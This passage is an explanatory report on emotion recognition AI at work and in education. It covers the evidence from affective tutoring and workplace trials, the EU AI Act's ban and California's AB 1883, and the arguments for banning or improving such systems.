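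However, D'Mello and colleagues give no effect sizes for the emotional version, so it's hard to tell whether a school would notice the difference. If half the learners in each group had little prior knowledge, the main result compares two groups of about 21 people. With two sessions and two levels of knowledge, a difference could also have turned up by chance in any of four comparisons.

The experiment also can't show whether detecting emotions was necessary. The ordinary tutor offered no emotional support, so the learners may have benefited from the encouragement itself, regardless of when it came. To test this, researchers need a third group that gets the same support at random moments.

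The UNC-ITSPOKE experiment tested a tutor that taught physics through spoken conversation and gave extra explanations when a learner's answer was correct but sounded uncertain. One comparison group got no response to uncertainty, and another got the extra explanations at random points. Learners who got them when they sounded uncertain did slightly better than both groups, but the differences were not significant. The researchers partly blamed the detector, which missed many chances to help. That may be right, but the benefit of timing explanations to a learner's uncertainty remains unproven until a better detector produces a clear gain.

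The GazeTutor results also depended on learners' scholastic aptitude. All 48 people used the tutor both with and without the gaze messages, on different topics. With the messages, those with high aptitude learned substantially more, those with average aptitude learned slightly more, and those with low aptitude learned somewhat less. A school that bought it to help struggling pupils could widen the gap between them and the rest. Affective AutoTutor, however, helped people who knew little about the topic, so researchers can't assume that either weaker or stronger students benefit most.

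The Affective Learning Companion copied children's expressions and posture while they solved a puzzle, and some children also heard messages that effort strengthens the mind. Girls who got both the copying and the messages were less frustrated than girls who got only one. But the researchers found this only after the planned comparisons had shown no effect, and each group had only seven or eight children of each sex.

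Even a correct reading can lead to the wrong response. A bored pupil might be told why maths matters, for example, but D'Mello and colleagues cite an experiment in which this explanation made students who doubted their ability feel threatened and value the subject less.

Some interventions improved both mood and learning without any monitoring. In one experiment, 93 people studied the US Constitution. Some were told to imagine that they were checking it for errors as part of a job application to a powerful law firm. They were more engaged, less confused and less frustrated than people who had no special instructions. They also learned more than that group and more than people who checked for errors without imagining the job. A follow-up with 138 people again found benefits.

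Other tutoring programs have asked learners how they feel and responded to the answer, which requires no camera. All these experiments date from about 2014 or earlier, and current software may be better at detection and conversation. A new trial would need to compare a current program that detects emotion with a modern one that doesn't, because better tutoring alone could raise results.

### Evidence of benefit at work

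Employers have less evidence of benefits. Roemmich and colleagues wrote in 2023 that claims of better results for organisations were not scientifically well established. Elsewhere in the paper they call the "potential benefits" to organisations well established, but they cite the same two sources they gave for the unproven claims. In her 2025 essay for Interactions, Andalibi still described the promised profits as unproven.

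Improved wellbeing is the hardest benefit to demonstrate, because monitoring can itself cause stress. If recorded stress fell after a company introduced wristbands, the cause might be a quieter season, a new manager, or staff learning what the software looks for. The company would need to choose at random which teams wore the wristbands, then compare them with the other teams using separate measures of stress, such as anonymous surveys and sick leave.

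Monitoring for safety is more promising, since an exhausted machine operator can injure someone. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a team leader at a factory with dangerous machinery who thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents. But she worried that software would misread her face, because people already think she looks stern or upset when she is happy. An employer could address her concern by detecting only fatigue, not emotions, but would still need to show that the alerts reduced accidents.

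Performance at a call centre would be easier to test. An employer could randomly split agents into three groups, with one getting prompts based on their voices, another getting the same number of prompts at random times, and the third getting none. If agents with random prompts did just as well as those with voice-based prompts, the voice analysis would be adding nothing. The employer should also count how many agents quit in each group, because prompts that raise customer ratings could also exhaust staff.

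## What does the European Union's ban cover?

An employer in the European Union probably couldn't run that call-centre trial legally. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from faces, voices, typing rhythm and heartbeats, but not from written text. It protects workers and pupils but not customers.

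The Act states the ban in only one sentence. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and it could reject any of the Commission's examples.

### The reasons for the ban

EU laws begin with numbered recitals that explain lawmakers' reasons. In Recital 44, lawmakers expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems, citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These correspond to three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues set for reading emotion from a face, in a review that the Commission cites in a footnote. Lawmakers also argued that the systems can lead to discrimination and intrude on people's rights, especially where one side has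 much more power than the other.

The argument about power explains the ban's limits better than the argument about weak science. If the science is too weak for reading a cashier's face, it is also too weak for reading her customer's, but the ban covers only the cashier. The ban would also apply to software that read every face correctly, because Article 5(1)(f) sets no accuracy threshold. This matters for cases like the pregnant healthcare worker's, where the readings seem to have been right and still did harm.

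The Commission divides the article into four conditions, and a system is illegal only if it meets them all.

### Selling, installing or using the system

The ban covers anyone who places a system for inferring emotions in workplaces or schools on the EU market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. It therefore applies to vendors as well as to schools and employers. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025), a guide to the ban from the Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, includes an invented case in which a Chinese company sells classroom cameras to Danish schools. The ban applies because the schools put the system into service in the EU.

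A manager who uploads a clip of an employee to a general-purpose model and asks what the employee is feeling would presumably also break the law, even though nobody designed the model to recognize emotions.

### Inferring an emotion

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the European Commission uses this definition to interpret the ban. Identifying means comparing a face or voice with patterns programmed in advance. Inferring includes machine learning, so the ban covers both hand-written rules and neural networks.

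Recital 18 lists 11 emotions, among them happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The list omits fear, boredom and confusion, but it is only illustrative, and the Commission wants it read broadly. The Commission's examples of prohibited uses include measuring employees' boredom and inferring students' interest and attention.

The example about attention matters for engagement detection. The Commission refers to an "emotion recognition AI system" that infers attention, so a vendor could argue that its product measures mental effort rather than feelings. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen leaves less room for this argument. In its other hypothetical case, a company analyses faces and voices in meeting rooms to find employees with low enthusiasm, and the agency counts a conclusion about whether someone is engaged as an inferred emotion.

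Pain and fatigue are physical states under Recital 18, not emotions. The Danish agency also counts a high pulse and muscle tension as physical states, but it counts stress as an emotional one. The ban therefore covers a wristband that turns a worker's pulse into a stress score, but not one that only shows the pulse. MetLife's coffee-cup prompt for agents who sound tired might be legal in the EU, but a prompt for agents who sound angry probably would not be.

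Software may also record a visible expression or movement as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its news presenters smile. Concluding that a presenter is happy would be emotion recognition.

This distinction is scientifically sound, but it gives workers limited protection. If a supermarket counts each cashier's smiles and the manager speaks to whoever has the fewest, the cashiers have the same reason to fake a smile as they would under an emotion detector. If the manager concludes from the counts that a cashier is unhappy, the supermarket may have used the system to infer an emotion. But Digitaliseringsstyrelsen says the ban applies only when the AI system itself draws the conclusion.

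A school like Hangzhou No. 11 would similarly have to remove the seven emotional states and probably the list of inattentive pupils, but it might still be allowed to mark pupils down for resting their heads on their desks.

### The source of the data

To fall under the ban, a system must also infer emotions from biometric data. The European Commission counts voices, typing rhythm, eye movements, heartbeats and brain signals as biometric data, but not written text, so wristbands and BrainCo's headbands can fall under the ban as easily as cameras. An employer can use software that labels an employee's Slack messages "angry" without breaking Article 5(1)(f), but not software that infers anger from how hard or fast she types.

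It is less clear whether the ban covers software that transcribes a phone call and analyses only the words, because the text comes from speech. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen excludes written content but lists a person's use of language as biometric data, along with tone of voice.

### Work and education

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars, building sites and video calls. The ban covers contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also covers job applicants, so a company can't analyse their emotions in a recorded interview.

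In education, the ban covers public and private institutions at every level, online and in person, and extends to applicants for admission. The Commission's rough guide to what counts as an educational institution is whether it can award a certificate. An adult learning a language on her own may use an app that reads her emotions, but a school can't require its pupils to use the same app. A platform like 4 Little Trees would be illegal in an EU school, though a parent could presumably buy it for use at home.

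The table applies the conditions to common products, following the Commission's examples.

| System | Does the ban cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counter for presenters' smiles | No | It records only a movement |
| Fatigue alarm for drivers | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Dashboard showing office workers' stress, based on voices or wristbands | Yes | General wellbeing is not a medical reason |
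| Emotion analysis in a job interview | Yes | The workplace includes hiring |
| Exam monitor that tracks gaze | Only if it also detects emotions such as anxiety | Gaze is not an emotion |
| Call-centre software that detects customers' anger | No | Customers are not workers |
| Call-centre software that detects agents' anger | Yes, except for some training | Agents are workers |
| Emotion analysis of written text | No | Text is not biometric data |

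The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if the personnel department never sees the results and they can't affect the agent's assessment or promotion. They make a similar exception for role-play in education, such as training actors. But the Act itself lists only medical and safety reasons, so an employer who relies on the training exception risks a court overruling the guidelines. If Verint's call-centre product inferred emotions, it wouldn't qualify even under the guidelines, because it reportedly sent supervisors a report on their agents.

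Analysing customers is also risky, because the employee's voice is on the same call. The Commission gives little detail about how to separate the two voices. In its example of supermarket cameras used to detect suspicious customers, it requires only that the shop track no employees and have "sufficient safeguards".

### Medical and safety reasons

The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The employer or school also has to check whether a less intrusive method would work, and it can't use the data for anything else.

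Software meant to detect burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. Many of the Americans surveyed by Corvite and colleagues hoped emotion recognition would help with health problems, but the ban rules out this use.

An employer may measure stress or poor concentration where either creates a specific danger, for example among people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals. The factory team leader who thought software could prevent accidents might therefore see it introduced, but her employer couldn't use the readings to judge her work. The hospital nurses' wristbands are harder to assess because exhausted or stressed nurses can endanger patients, but the Commission says safety reasons don't justify general monitoring of stress at work.

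The exception can also cover tools that help autistic employees or students understand other people's emotions. The people whose faces these tools analyse may have no medical need themselves.

National governments can protect workers further. The Commission suggests that a country could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Intentions, mood and hidden functions

Lawmakers included "intentions" in the definition of an emotion recognition system but left the word out of the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, concludes that inferring intentions seems to be legal. The Commission says the ban does cover intentions, and gives the example of software that detects that a student is furious and about to become violent. The Dutch data protection authority also reads the ban as covering intentions, and applies it to home offices, distance learning,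 recruitment and admissions.

Suppose software analyses an employee's face in video calls and warns her manager that she is about to resign. If it first labels her unhappy, it has inferred an emotion and the ban applies. If it predicts her resignation directly from her face, whether the ban applies depends on whether a court follows the Commission or the wording of the article. The wording favours the vendor, because lawmakers may have deliberately left out a word they used in another provision.

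In practice, regulators appear to treat mood as covered by the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish it from emotion. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen considers software that infers a customer-service agent's mood from her voice illegal, and the Commission prohibits tools that monitor the "emotional tone" of teams on video calls. It would be strange if a vendor could avoid the ban by reporting a lasting bad mood instead of a moment of anger.

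The Commission says that measuring the general noise and mood at an event doesn't infer any particular person's emotions. By that logic, a microphone that measured only how noisy a classroom was would be legal. A graph of the class's average boredom would probably be illegal if the software had to judge each pupil's face to produce it. The Danish agency's hypothetical classroom system produces such a graph, though it also sends the teacher alerts about individual pupils. The ban therefore makes no obvious exception for averages, even though software is more reliable for comparing groups than for judging individuals.

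The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it is unclear whether the ban covers emotion recognition as a secondary function, such as in a meeting transcription tool that also reports emotions. The Commission partly answers this with its example of the exam monitor, which becomes illegal once the school also uses it to detect emotions. The Commission treats systems aimed at other people differently if they pick up workers only incidentally. For example, it considers software that looks for aggression in a football crowd legal even if it also films the security guards, as long as the operator takes steps to avoid screening the guards and makes sure the system doesn't harm them.

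Neither example settles whether the ban applies when a product can infer emotions but the employer has switched that function off. The employer is presumably not using emotion recognition. But the Commission says in a footnote that the capability to infer emotions can be enough for the ban to apply to a vendor placing the system on the market. If a court took that literally, the ban could affect any general-purpose model that can describe a face.

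### Two definitions of biometric data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts data as biometric only if they can uniquely identify a person or confirm their unique identity. The AI Act uses similar wording but omits that requirement. The Commission uses the Act's broader definition for the ban and the GDPR's for questions of data protection.

The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under Recital 14 of the Act, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, the ban would not cover systems that can't identify anyone. A wristband that sends only an average heart rate might be one of them.

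The Commission's interpretation fits the purpose of the ban better. An employer already knows which employee is wearing the wristband or is on the video call, so the harm doesn't depend on whether the software could identify her. But until the Court of Justice rules on the point, a vendor of heart-rate software has a plausible defence.

### Uses that remain legal

Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban is still a high-risk use under the Act. This includes medical and safety systems at work, as well as software that analyses customers. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, document the system's purpose and expected accuracy. Article 50(3) also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. Text analysis falls outside these rules as well as the ban, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data,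 but the GDPR still applies to it.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744. The ban on emotion inference stayed in force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main change was to postpone the high-risk requirements to 2027 and 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the Act, explains that the amendment rolled back nothing that already applied and delayed the high-risk requirements for the group of uses that includes emotion recognition by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment also added two prohibitions to Article 5, both of which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

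The duty to inform people under Article 50 was not delayed. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms that it has applied since 2 August 2026. A call centre that analyses its customers' voices therefore has to tell them now, but its software doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements for another year.

### Fines and early cases

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Armadillo's overview of the Act. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized ones. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million. Many vendors of emotion recognition are start-ups, and one with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000.

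European regulators acted against emotion recognition at work before the ban existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority found breaches of several key GDPR principles and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The authority also said the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable.

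The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, and still ruled against the bank. This makes the decision useful where the AI Act's ban doesn't apply, such as when a system analyses customers or written text.

The Italian authority, the Garante, issued a decision on the analysis of written text on 14 May 2026. It concerned Myndoor, a start-up near Milan that sells a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to PPC Land (2026), an employer buys the plug-in and employees choose whether to activate it. The software then analyses the messages they write for signs of stress and deletes the text afterwards. The employer can't see individual results but can request a weekly report on the whole workforce if at least ten employees are using the plug-in.

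The Garante doubted that ten users were always enough to keep people anonymous. Suppose ten users have an average stress score of 40, and the average rises to 45 when an eleventh joins the following week. If nobody else's score has changed, a manager who knows about the new user can calculate that person's score as 11 × 45 − 10 × 40, or 95. A real report would be harder to interpret this way because everyone's score changes from week to week, but the risk grows if the employer is small or knows who uses the plug-in.

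Only one company had ever received a report, and it couldn't have used the report to identify anyone. The Garante therefore closed the investigation without establishing a violation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning*. The regulator imposed no fine, but warned Myndoor that giving such reports to employers would probably break the law. It also told Myndoor to design the product so that employers couldn't get the information even indirectly.

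The Garante cited Article 5(1)(f) in its reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the ban doesn't cover text analysis. But PPC Land's account of the formal warning lists only articles of the GDPR and the Italian data protection code. A 1970 Italian statute already forbids employers to collect information about workers that is irrelevant to the job, and Italian law leaves preventive medicine at work to the occupational doctor. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how far the AI Act's ban extends. Judging by the decision, a safer design would show the worker her own stress score and show her employer nothing.

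In September 2026 Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections of practices prohibited by the AI Act, which included the telemarketing industry. The agency may have chosen telemarketing because companies there could use software that analyses agents' voices, but the inspections are not evidence that it found, or even looked for, emotion recognition. It supervises five of the Act's prohibitions, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, and prohibitions other than the one on emotion recognition, such as the one on manipulation, could also apply to telemarketers.

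## What have California and other places outside the EU restricted?

California's Assembly Bill 1883 is the nearest American equivalent to the EU's ban, but it protects only employees. It prohibits employers from using AI to infer how an employee feels or to collect data from an employee's nervous system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Elsewhere outside the EU, most rules that cover emotion recognition require consent or precautions instead of banning it.

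The bill's text sets no starting date. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Barnes & Thornburg (2026), another law firm, gives 1 January 2027 as the date for AB 1883.

### The two prohibitions

CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), a page in the news outlet's state legislation database, collects the bill's final text, amendments and committee reports. Under the final text, an employer must not use a surveillance tool that applies AI to employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". Nor may it use such a tool to collect neural data, which means information from measuring brain or nerve activity. A surveillance tool is almost any device or program that collects data on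 employees' actions, communications or bodies.

The law doesn't define "emotional state". An early version defined emotion recognition as the analysis of biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and heart rate, but legislators deleted that definition in April. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, but the final text isn't limited to biometric data. Software that labels an employee's Slack messages "angry" therefore seems illegal in California, although the EU's ban doesn't cover written text.

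Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, is harder to classify. The trade publication HR Dive reports that Patty identifies when employees use phrases associated with friendliness, and that the company describes it as a coaching tool. Counting how often someone says "thank you" records only words, but if the software inferred from them that an employee was in a bad mood, the ban would probably apply.

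The ban on neural data applies whether or not an employer infers emotions, so it would cover using a headband like BrainCo's with AI even to measure concentration. A wristband that records pulse or sweat probably doesn't collect neural data, because it measures the heart and skin instead of the nerves that control them. But an employer that used AI to turn those readings into a stress score would probably break the ban on inferring emotions.

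### Teachers but not pupils

The definition of "employer" includes private companies, state agencies, cities, counties, public universities and school districts, as well as labour contractors and the businesses that hire workers through them.

A school district therefore can't use AI to judge from a teacher's voice whether she is stressed, but AB 1883 doesn't stop it from using the same software on her pupils. The law protects pupils who have jobs only while they are at work. A system like Hangzhou No. 11's could be legal under this law if its cameras analysed only pupils.

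The law also seems to exclude job applicants, because they are not yet employees. Earlier versions protected independent contractors, but legislators removed that protection in August.

### A camera in a delivery van

The safety clause is the hardest part of the law to interpret. It allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. A broad reading would make any tool with a safety purpose legal, even if it infers emotions. Barnes & Thornburg read the clause more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they don't infer emotions or collect neural data.

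A camera that watches a delivery driver shows where the two readings differ.

| What the camera does | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a phone in her hand or eyes off the road | Legal | Legal |
| Warns her that she is drowsy | Legal | Probably legal, because drowsiness is not usually considered an emotion |
| Warns her that she is angry | Legal | Illegal |
| Sends her manager a weekly anger score for her appraisal | Probably illegal | Illegal |

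The broad reading fits the wording better. On the narrow reading, the clause permits only what the ban never prohibited, so the words "to ensure safety" have no effect. In July, legislators also deleted the clause's express exclusion of safety tools whose AI made inferences from workers' emotions. But the committee reports on the July amendments list what the bill would no longer prohibit and don't mention a new safety exemption, which would be odd if legislators had meant to create one.

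The broad reading would leave a large gap, because the law doesn't define safety. An employer could monitor everyone's anger and say that it wanted to prevent violence.

The legality of some useful safety equipment depends on the answer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SmartCap, a band that the mining-equipment company Wenco sells to employers to detect fatigue from brain signals. Fatigue probably isn't an emotional state, but the band collects neural data. If it uses AI to do so, it would be legal only on the broad reading.

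A separate exemption covers the development of aircraft for national airspace, and of products or services for defence, national security, the military or space. It applies only where a tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. A company couldn't rely on the exemption to monitor the mood of its canteen staff merely because it is a defence contractor.

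### What legislators removed

The bill's author, Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, introduced a similar bill, AB 1221, in 2025, but it didn't get past the Assembly's appropriations committee. AB 1883 was originally much broader than the version Newsom signed.

| Amendment in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Replaced bans on emotion and gait recognition technology with bans on making inferences about emotions or from gait; added the safety clause |
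| 18 May | Narrowed the limit on facial recognition, from allowing it only for opening locks to forbidding inferences used to dismiss or discipline workers; added the defence exemption |
| 2 July | Removed the limits on gait and facial recognition, and the bans on inferring protected characteristics or protected activity; limited the bill to tools that use AI |
| 13 August | Removed workers' right to sue and protection for independent contractors |
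| 21 August | Changed "capable of" inferring emotions to using a tool "for" inferring them; made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional |

The July amendments removed the ban on inferring protected activity, which includes organising a union. This ban was one of the main things the unions had wanted. The bill author's statement in a late August report still described a ban on inferring immigration status and the likelihood of unionising, although both had been removed from the bill weeks earlier.

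The change from "capable of" to "for" matters to any company that buys general-purpose software. Under the July wording, an employer might have broken the law by using a meeting tool that could read emotions, even with that function switched off. The final wording applies only if the employer uses the tool to read emotions. EU law is less clear on whether an unused emotion-reading function is restricted.

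### Would it catch ordinary security cameras?

Cities and counties objected that the bill could prohibit routine equipment, including security cameras, key fobs, ID badges, GPS trackers and office chat programs. They also thought some technologies it named sounded like science fiction. Business groups added that cameras can't switch off automatically during a strike, and wanted exceptions for tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting, theft or inappropriate behaviour towards customers.

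The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the April amendments appeared to address many of these concerns, because employers could keep their surveillance equipment and would lose only a few invasive uses of it. It rejected the comparison with science fiction by pointing to companies already selling such products. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, argued that other means could be just as effective for the purposes business groups had listed.

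Later amendments resolved most of the remaining objections. The strike example concerned the ban on inferring protected activity, which legislators dropped in July. An ordinary camera or key fob doesn't use AI to infer emotions, so the final law doesn't restrict it. A tool that detects shouting measures loudness, so it would probably be legal too, but one that labels the person shouting as angry might not be.

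The Assembly's appropriations committee thought that, under the May wording, an employer might face enforcement over a newer security camera whose AI can detect a person's unease. Under the final law, the employer could face enforcement only if it used the camera to detect unease in employees, and it might then argue that it was ensuring safety.

### Who can enforce it?

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner can investigate and issue citations. Public prosecutors can also bring cases, though their general power to enforce parts of the Labor Code currently expires at the start of 2029. Either can ask a court to stop the monitoring and award punitive damages and legal costs.

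The law doesn't specify what counts as one violation. Suppose a call centre analyses the voices of 200 agents on 250 days a year. The maximum penalty is $500 if the whole system is one violation, $100,000 if each agent counts separately, and $25 million if each agent counts again every day. Barnes & Thornburg warn that penalties could add up if authorities count by employee, use or incident. But legislators deleted the words "per employee" from the penalty clause in April, which gives employers an argument against the higher totals.

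It is also unclear whether workers still have any way to sue. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) wrongly told the bureau's members in September that employees could sue under the bill, weeks after legislators had removed that right. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that only one of the session's AI and privacy laws, on chatbots for children, created a right for individuals to sue.

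However, AB 1883 still has a clause under which "an employee" may recover a penalty. A Senate committee also noted that the Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue for civil penalties when an employer violates the Labor Code. Workers' lawyers may try to use that act, since AB 1883 is part of the code. If they fail, enforcement will depend heavily on an office that can choose not to pursue a complaint. The state estimated that enforcement would cost about $2.5 million a year.

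### Compared with the EU's ban

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion inferred from written messages | Not covered, according to the European Commission | Apparently illegal |
| Job applicants | Protected | Apparently not protected |
| Independent contractors | Protected | Not protected |
| Pupils | Protected | Not protected |
| Brain signals used to detect fatigue | Not covered | Illegal if the tool uses AI, unless the safety clause applies |
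| Medical reasons | Exception | No exception |
| Companies that sell the software | Covered | Not covered |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover for large companies | $500 per violation |

California's law is stricter than the EU's in a few cases. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, AB 1883 makes no exception for training call-centre agents. Because the ban refers to "an individual's" emotional state, not an employee's, it might also cover a tool that records both sides of a call but assesses only the customer's emotions. An employer could argue that it isn't using the AI on employees.

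### Other American rules

Other Californian rules give job applicants some protection. Civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 state that software analysing an applicant's facial expressions or tone of voice could discriminate by race, sex or disability, and that employers may have to offer an alternative. The state's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require larger businesses to assess the risks before training emotion recognition software on personal data. Newsom signed SB 947 on the same day as AB 1883, and it takes effect in July 2027. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

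Illinois relies mainly on consent. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to tell applicants that AI will analyse their videos, explain how it works and get their agreement. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent before a company collects someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. The 2008 act doesn't mention emotions, but software that maps points on a face to read expressions may collect such a scan.

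The Illinois privacy act lets people sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. A company that scanned 200 workers' faces without consent could owe between $200,000 and $1 million. But the act expressly allows employers to make signing the consent form a condition of employment, so it would not have helped the call-centre worker whose colleague had to leave after refusing to sign.

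Maryland also requires employers to get a signed waiver from an applicant before using facial recognition to create a template of the applicant's face during an interview. This requirement could apply to emotion recognition software that creates such a template, but not to software that analyses only the voice.

New York State banned facial recognition in schools in 2023, but the law covers technology that verifies who someone is. It apparently would not apply to an engagement detector that rated pupils without identifying them.

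Lawmakers elsewhere in the United States have proposed banning emotion recognition at work. New York's BOSS Act, introduced in 2023, proposed to forbid monitoring tools that include it. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored AB 1883, called its newly signed bills the first of their kind in the country.

### Britain, China and South Korea

The UK has no specific ban on emotion recognition. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against "immature" technologies that analyse emotions from signals such as gaze, facial movements, heartbeats and skin moisture. It said it had not yet seen any emotion technology that met data protection law, and that it would investigate organisations that failed to act responsibly.

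The regulator's main guidance on biometrics, published in 2024, is mostly about identifying people. In its 2025 strategy, the regulator returned to emotions and promised to set a high bar for the lawful use of AI that infers them from people's bodies or behaviour. A British employer that scores staff by their expressions therefore has good reason to expect trouble, but the regulator would have to show that the employer had broken general data protection law.

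The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose members include the UK and Turkey, went further in 2021. In non-binding guidelines, its data protection committee called for a ban on linking emotion recognition to hiring, insurance or education.

China's rules cover personal data in general. In 2019, after a university in Nanjing installed cameras to check attendance and attention, an education ministry official said the government would curb and regulate facial recognition in schools. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric data, and all data about children under 14, as sensitive. A school may process such data only for a specific purpose and when sufficiently necessary, and it needs a parent's consent for children under 14. These conditions could prevent a school from scoring pupils' faces, but they are less likely to stop software that counts raised heads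 among adult students without identifying anyone.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates uses of AI that could seriously affect people's lives or rights, including hiring decisions and the evaluation of school pupils. Companies must manage the risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight. The act doesn't single out emotion recognition, so an employer could still rank applicants by their expressions if it met these requirements.

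## Should these systems be banned, limited or improved?

The EU bans most emotion inference at work and in education, California bans it for employees, and most other places rely on consent or general privacy law. Campaigners for tighter rules argue that the software doesn't measure what it's supposed to measure. Separately, they argue that schools and employers shouldn't read the feelings of people who can't refuse, even when the readings are right. Better software would answer the first argument but could strengthen the second.

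### If the readings are wrong

The *2019 AI Now Report*, from the AI Now Institute at New York University, urged regulators to ban emotion recognition in important decisions, such as who gets a job, what someone pays for insurance or how a school rates a pupil. It cited the technology's "contested scientific foundations". The proposed ban would not have covered trivial uses, such as a game that responds to a player's smile.

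In a joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2021) called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted to prohibit it except in specified cases, mainly health and research. They also recommended banning AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", and gave the polygraph as an example.

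The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, takes the strictest position. In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), EPIC asks for a ban in all settings. Failing that, it wants the Dutch data protection authority to apply the EU's ban without the medical and safety exceptions. The authority has since described emotion recognition as "dubious and risky" and called for strict regulation, according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025).

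In a 2021 essay for Time, Kate Crawford, who co-wrote the AI Now report, argued that countries should require thorough testing of AI systems, including emotion recognition, as many already do for drugs and vaccines. Unlike a ban, this would let companies sell products that passed.

The evidence best supports the argument for a ban based on poor validity when software judges individuals by their faces. EPIC overstates it by writing that recognising emotion from outward signs is "likely impossible", since most studies have found weak links rather than none. Poor validity alone also doesn't justify a ban. Governments let adults buy horoscopes, for example, though these don't predict behaviour. But pupils don't choose classroom software and have to live with its mistakes, so even the argument from validity depends partly on who holds power.

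### If the readings are right

Paul Ekman thinks that faces show basic emotions, but he still wants governments to regulate emotion recognition heavily. Scientific American reports that he considers it a serious threat to privacy. A person can therefore accept the privacy argument for regulation while rejecting the argument that faces don't reveal emotions.

The philosopher Alexandra Prégent has developed the second argument in most detail. In her 2026 thesis, she assumes that the software works and asks what could still be wrong with it. Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes one of her scenarios, in which a system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable when she arrives at a hospital. She is going through a divorce and worrying about one of her children, but she insists that she can operate. Her employer stops her, and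 she has to explain her private life to defend her competence.

In this scenario, the system may have read the surgeon's distress correctly, but nobody has shown that such distress makes a surgeon less safe. Better research could settle that question. Prégent's objection would remain even if the hospital let the surgeon operate, because her employer would still have learned something she had chosen not to share at work.

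In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), Prégent explains why being able to choose which feelings to show matters. A teacher may hide her frustration to avoid discouraging a struggling pupil, and someone may apologise sincerely while still feeling irritated. Both acts depend on others being unable to see everything the person feels. If software showed the teacher's frustration to her supervisor, she could be judged for feeling it rather than on how well she contained it.

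Accuracy makes this worse because it leaves no room for doubt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are distressed, and all 100 would tell a manager they are fine.

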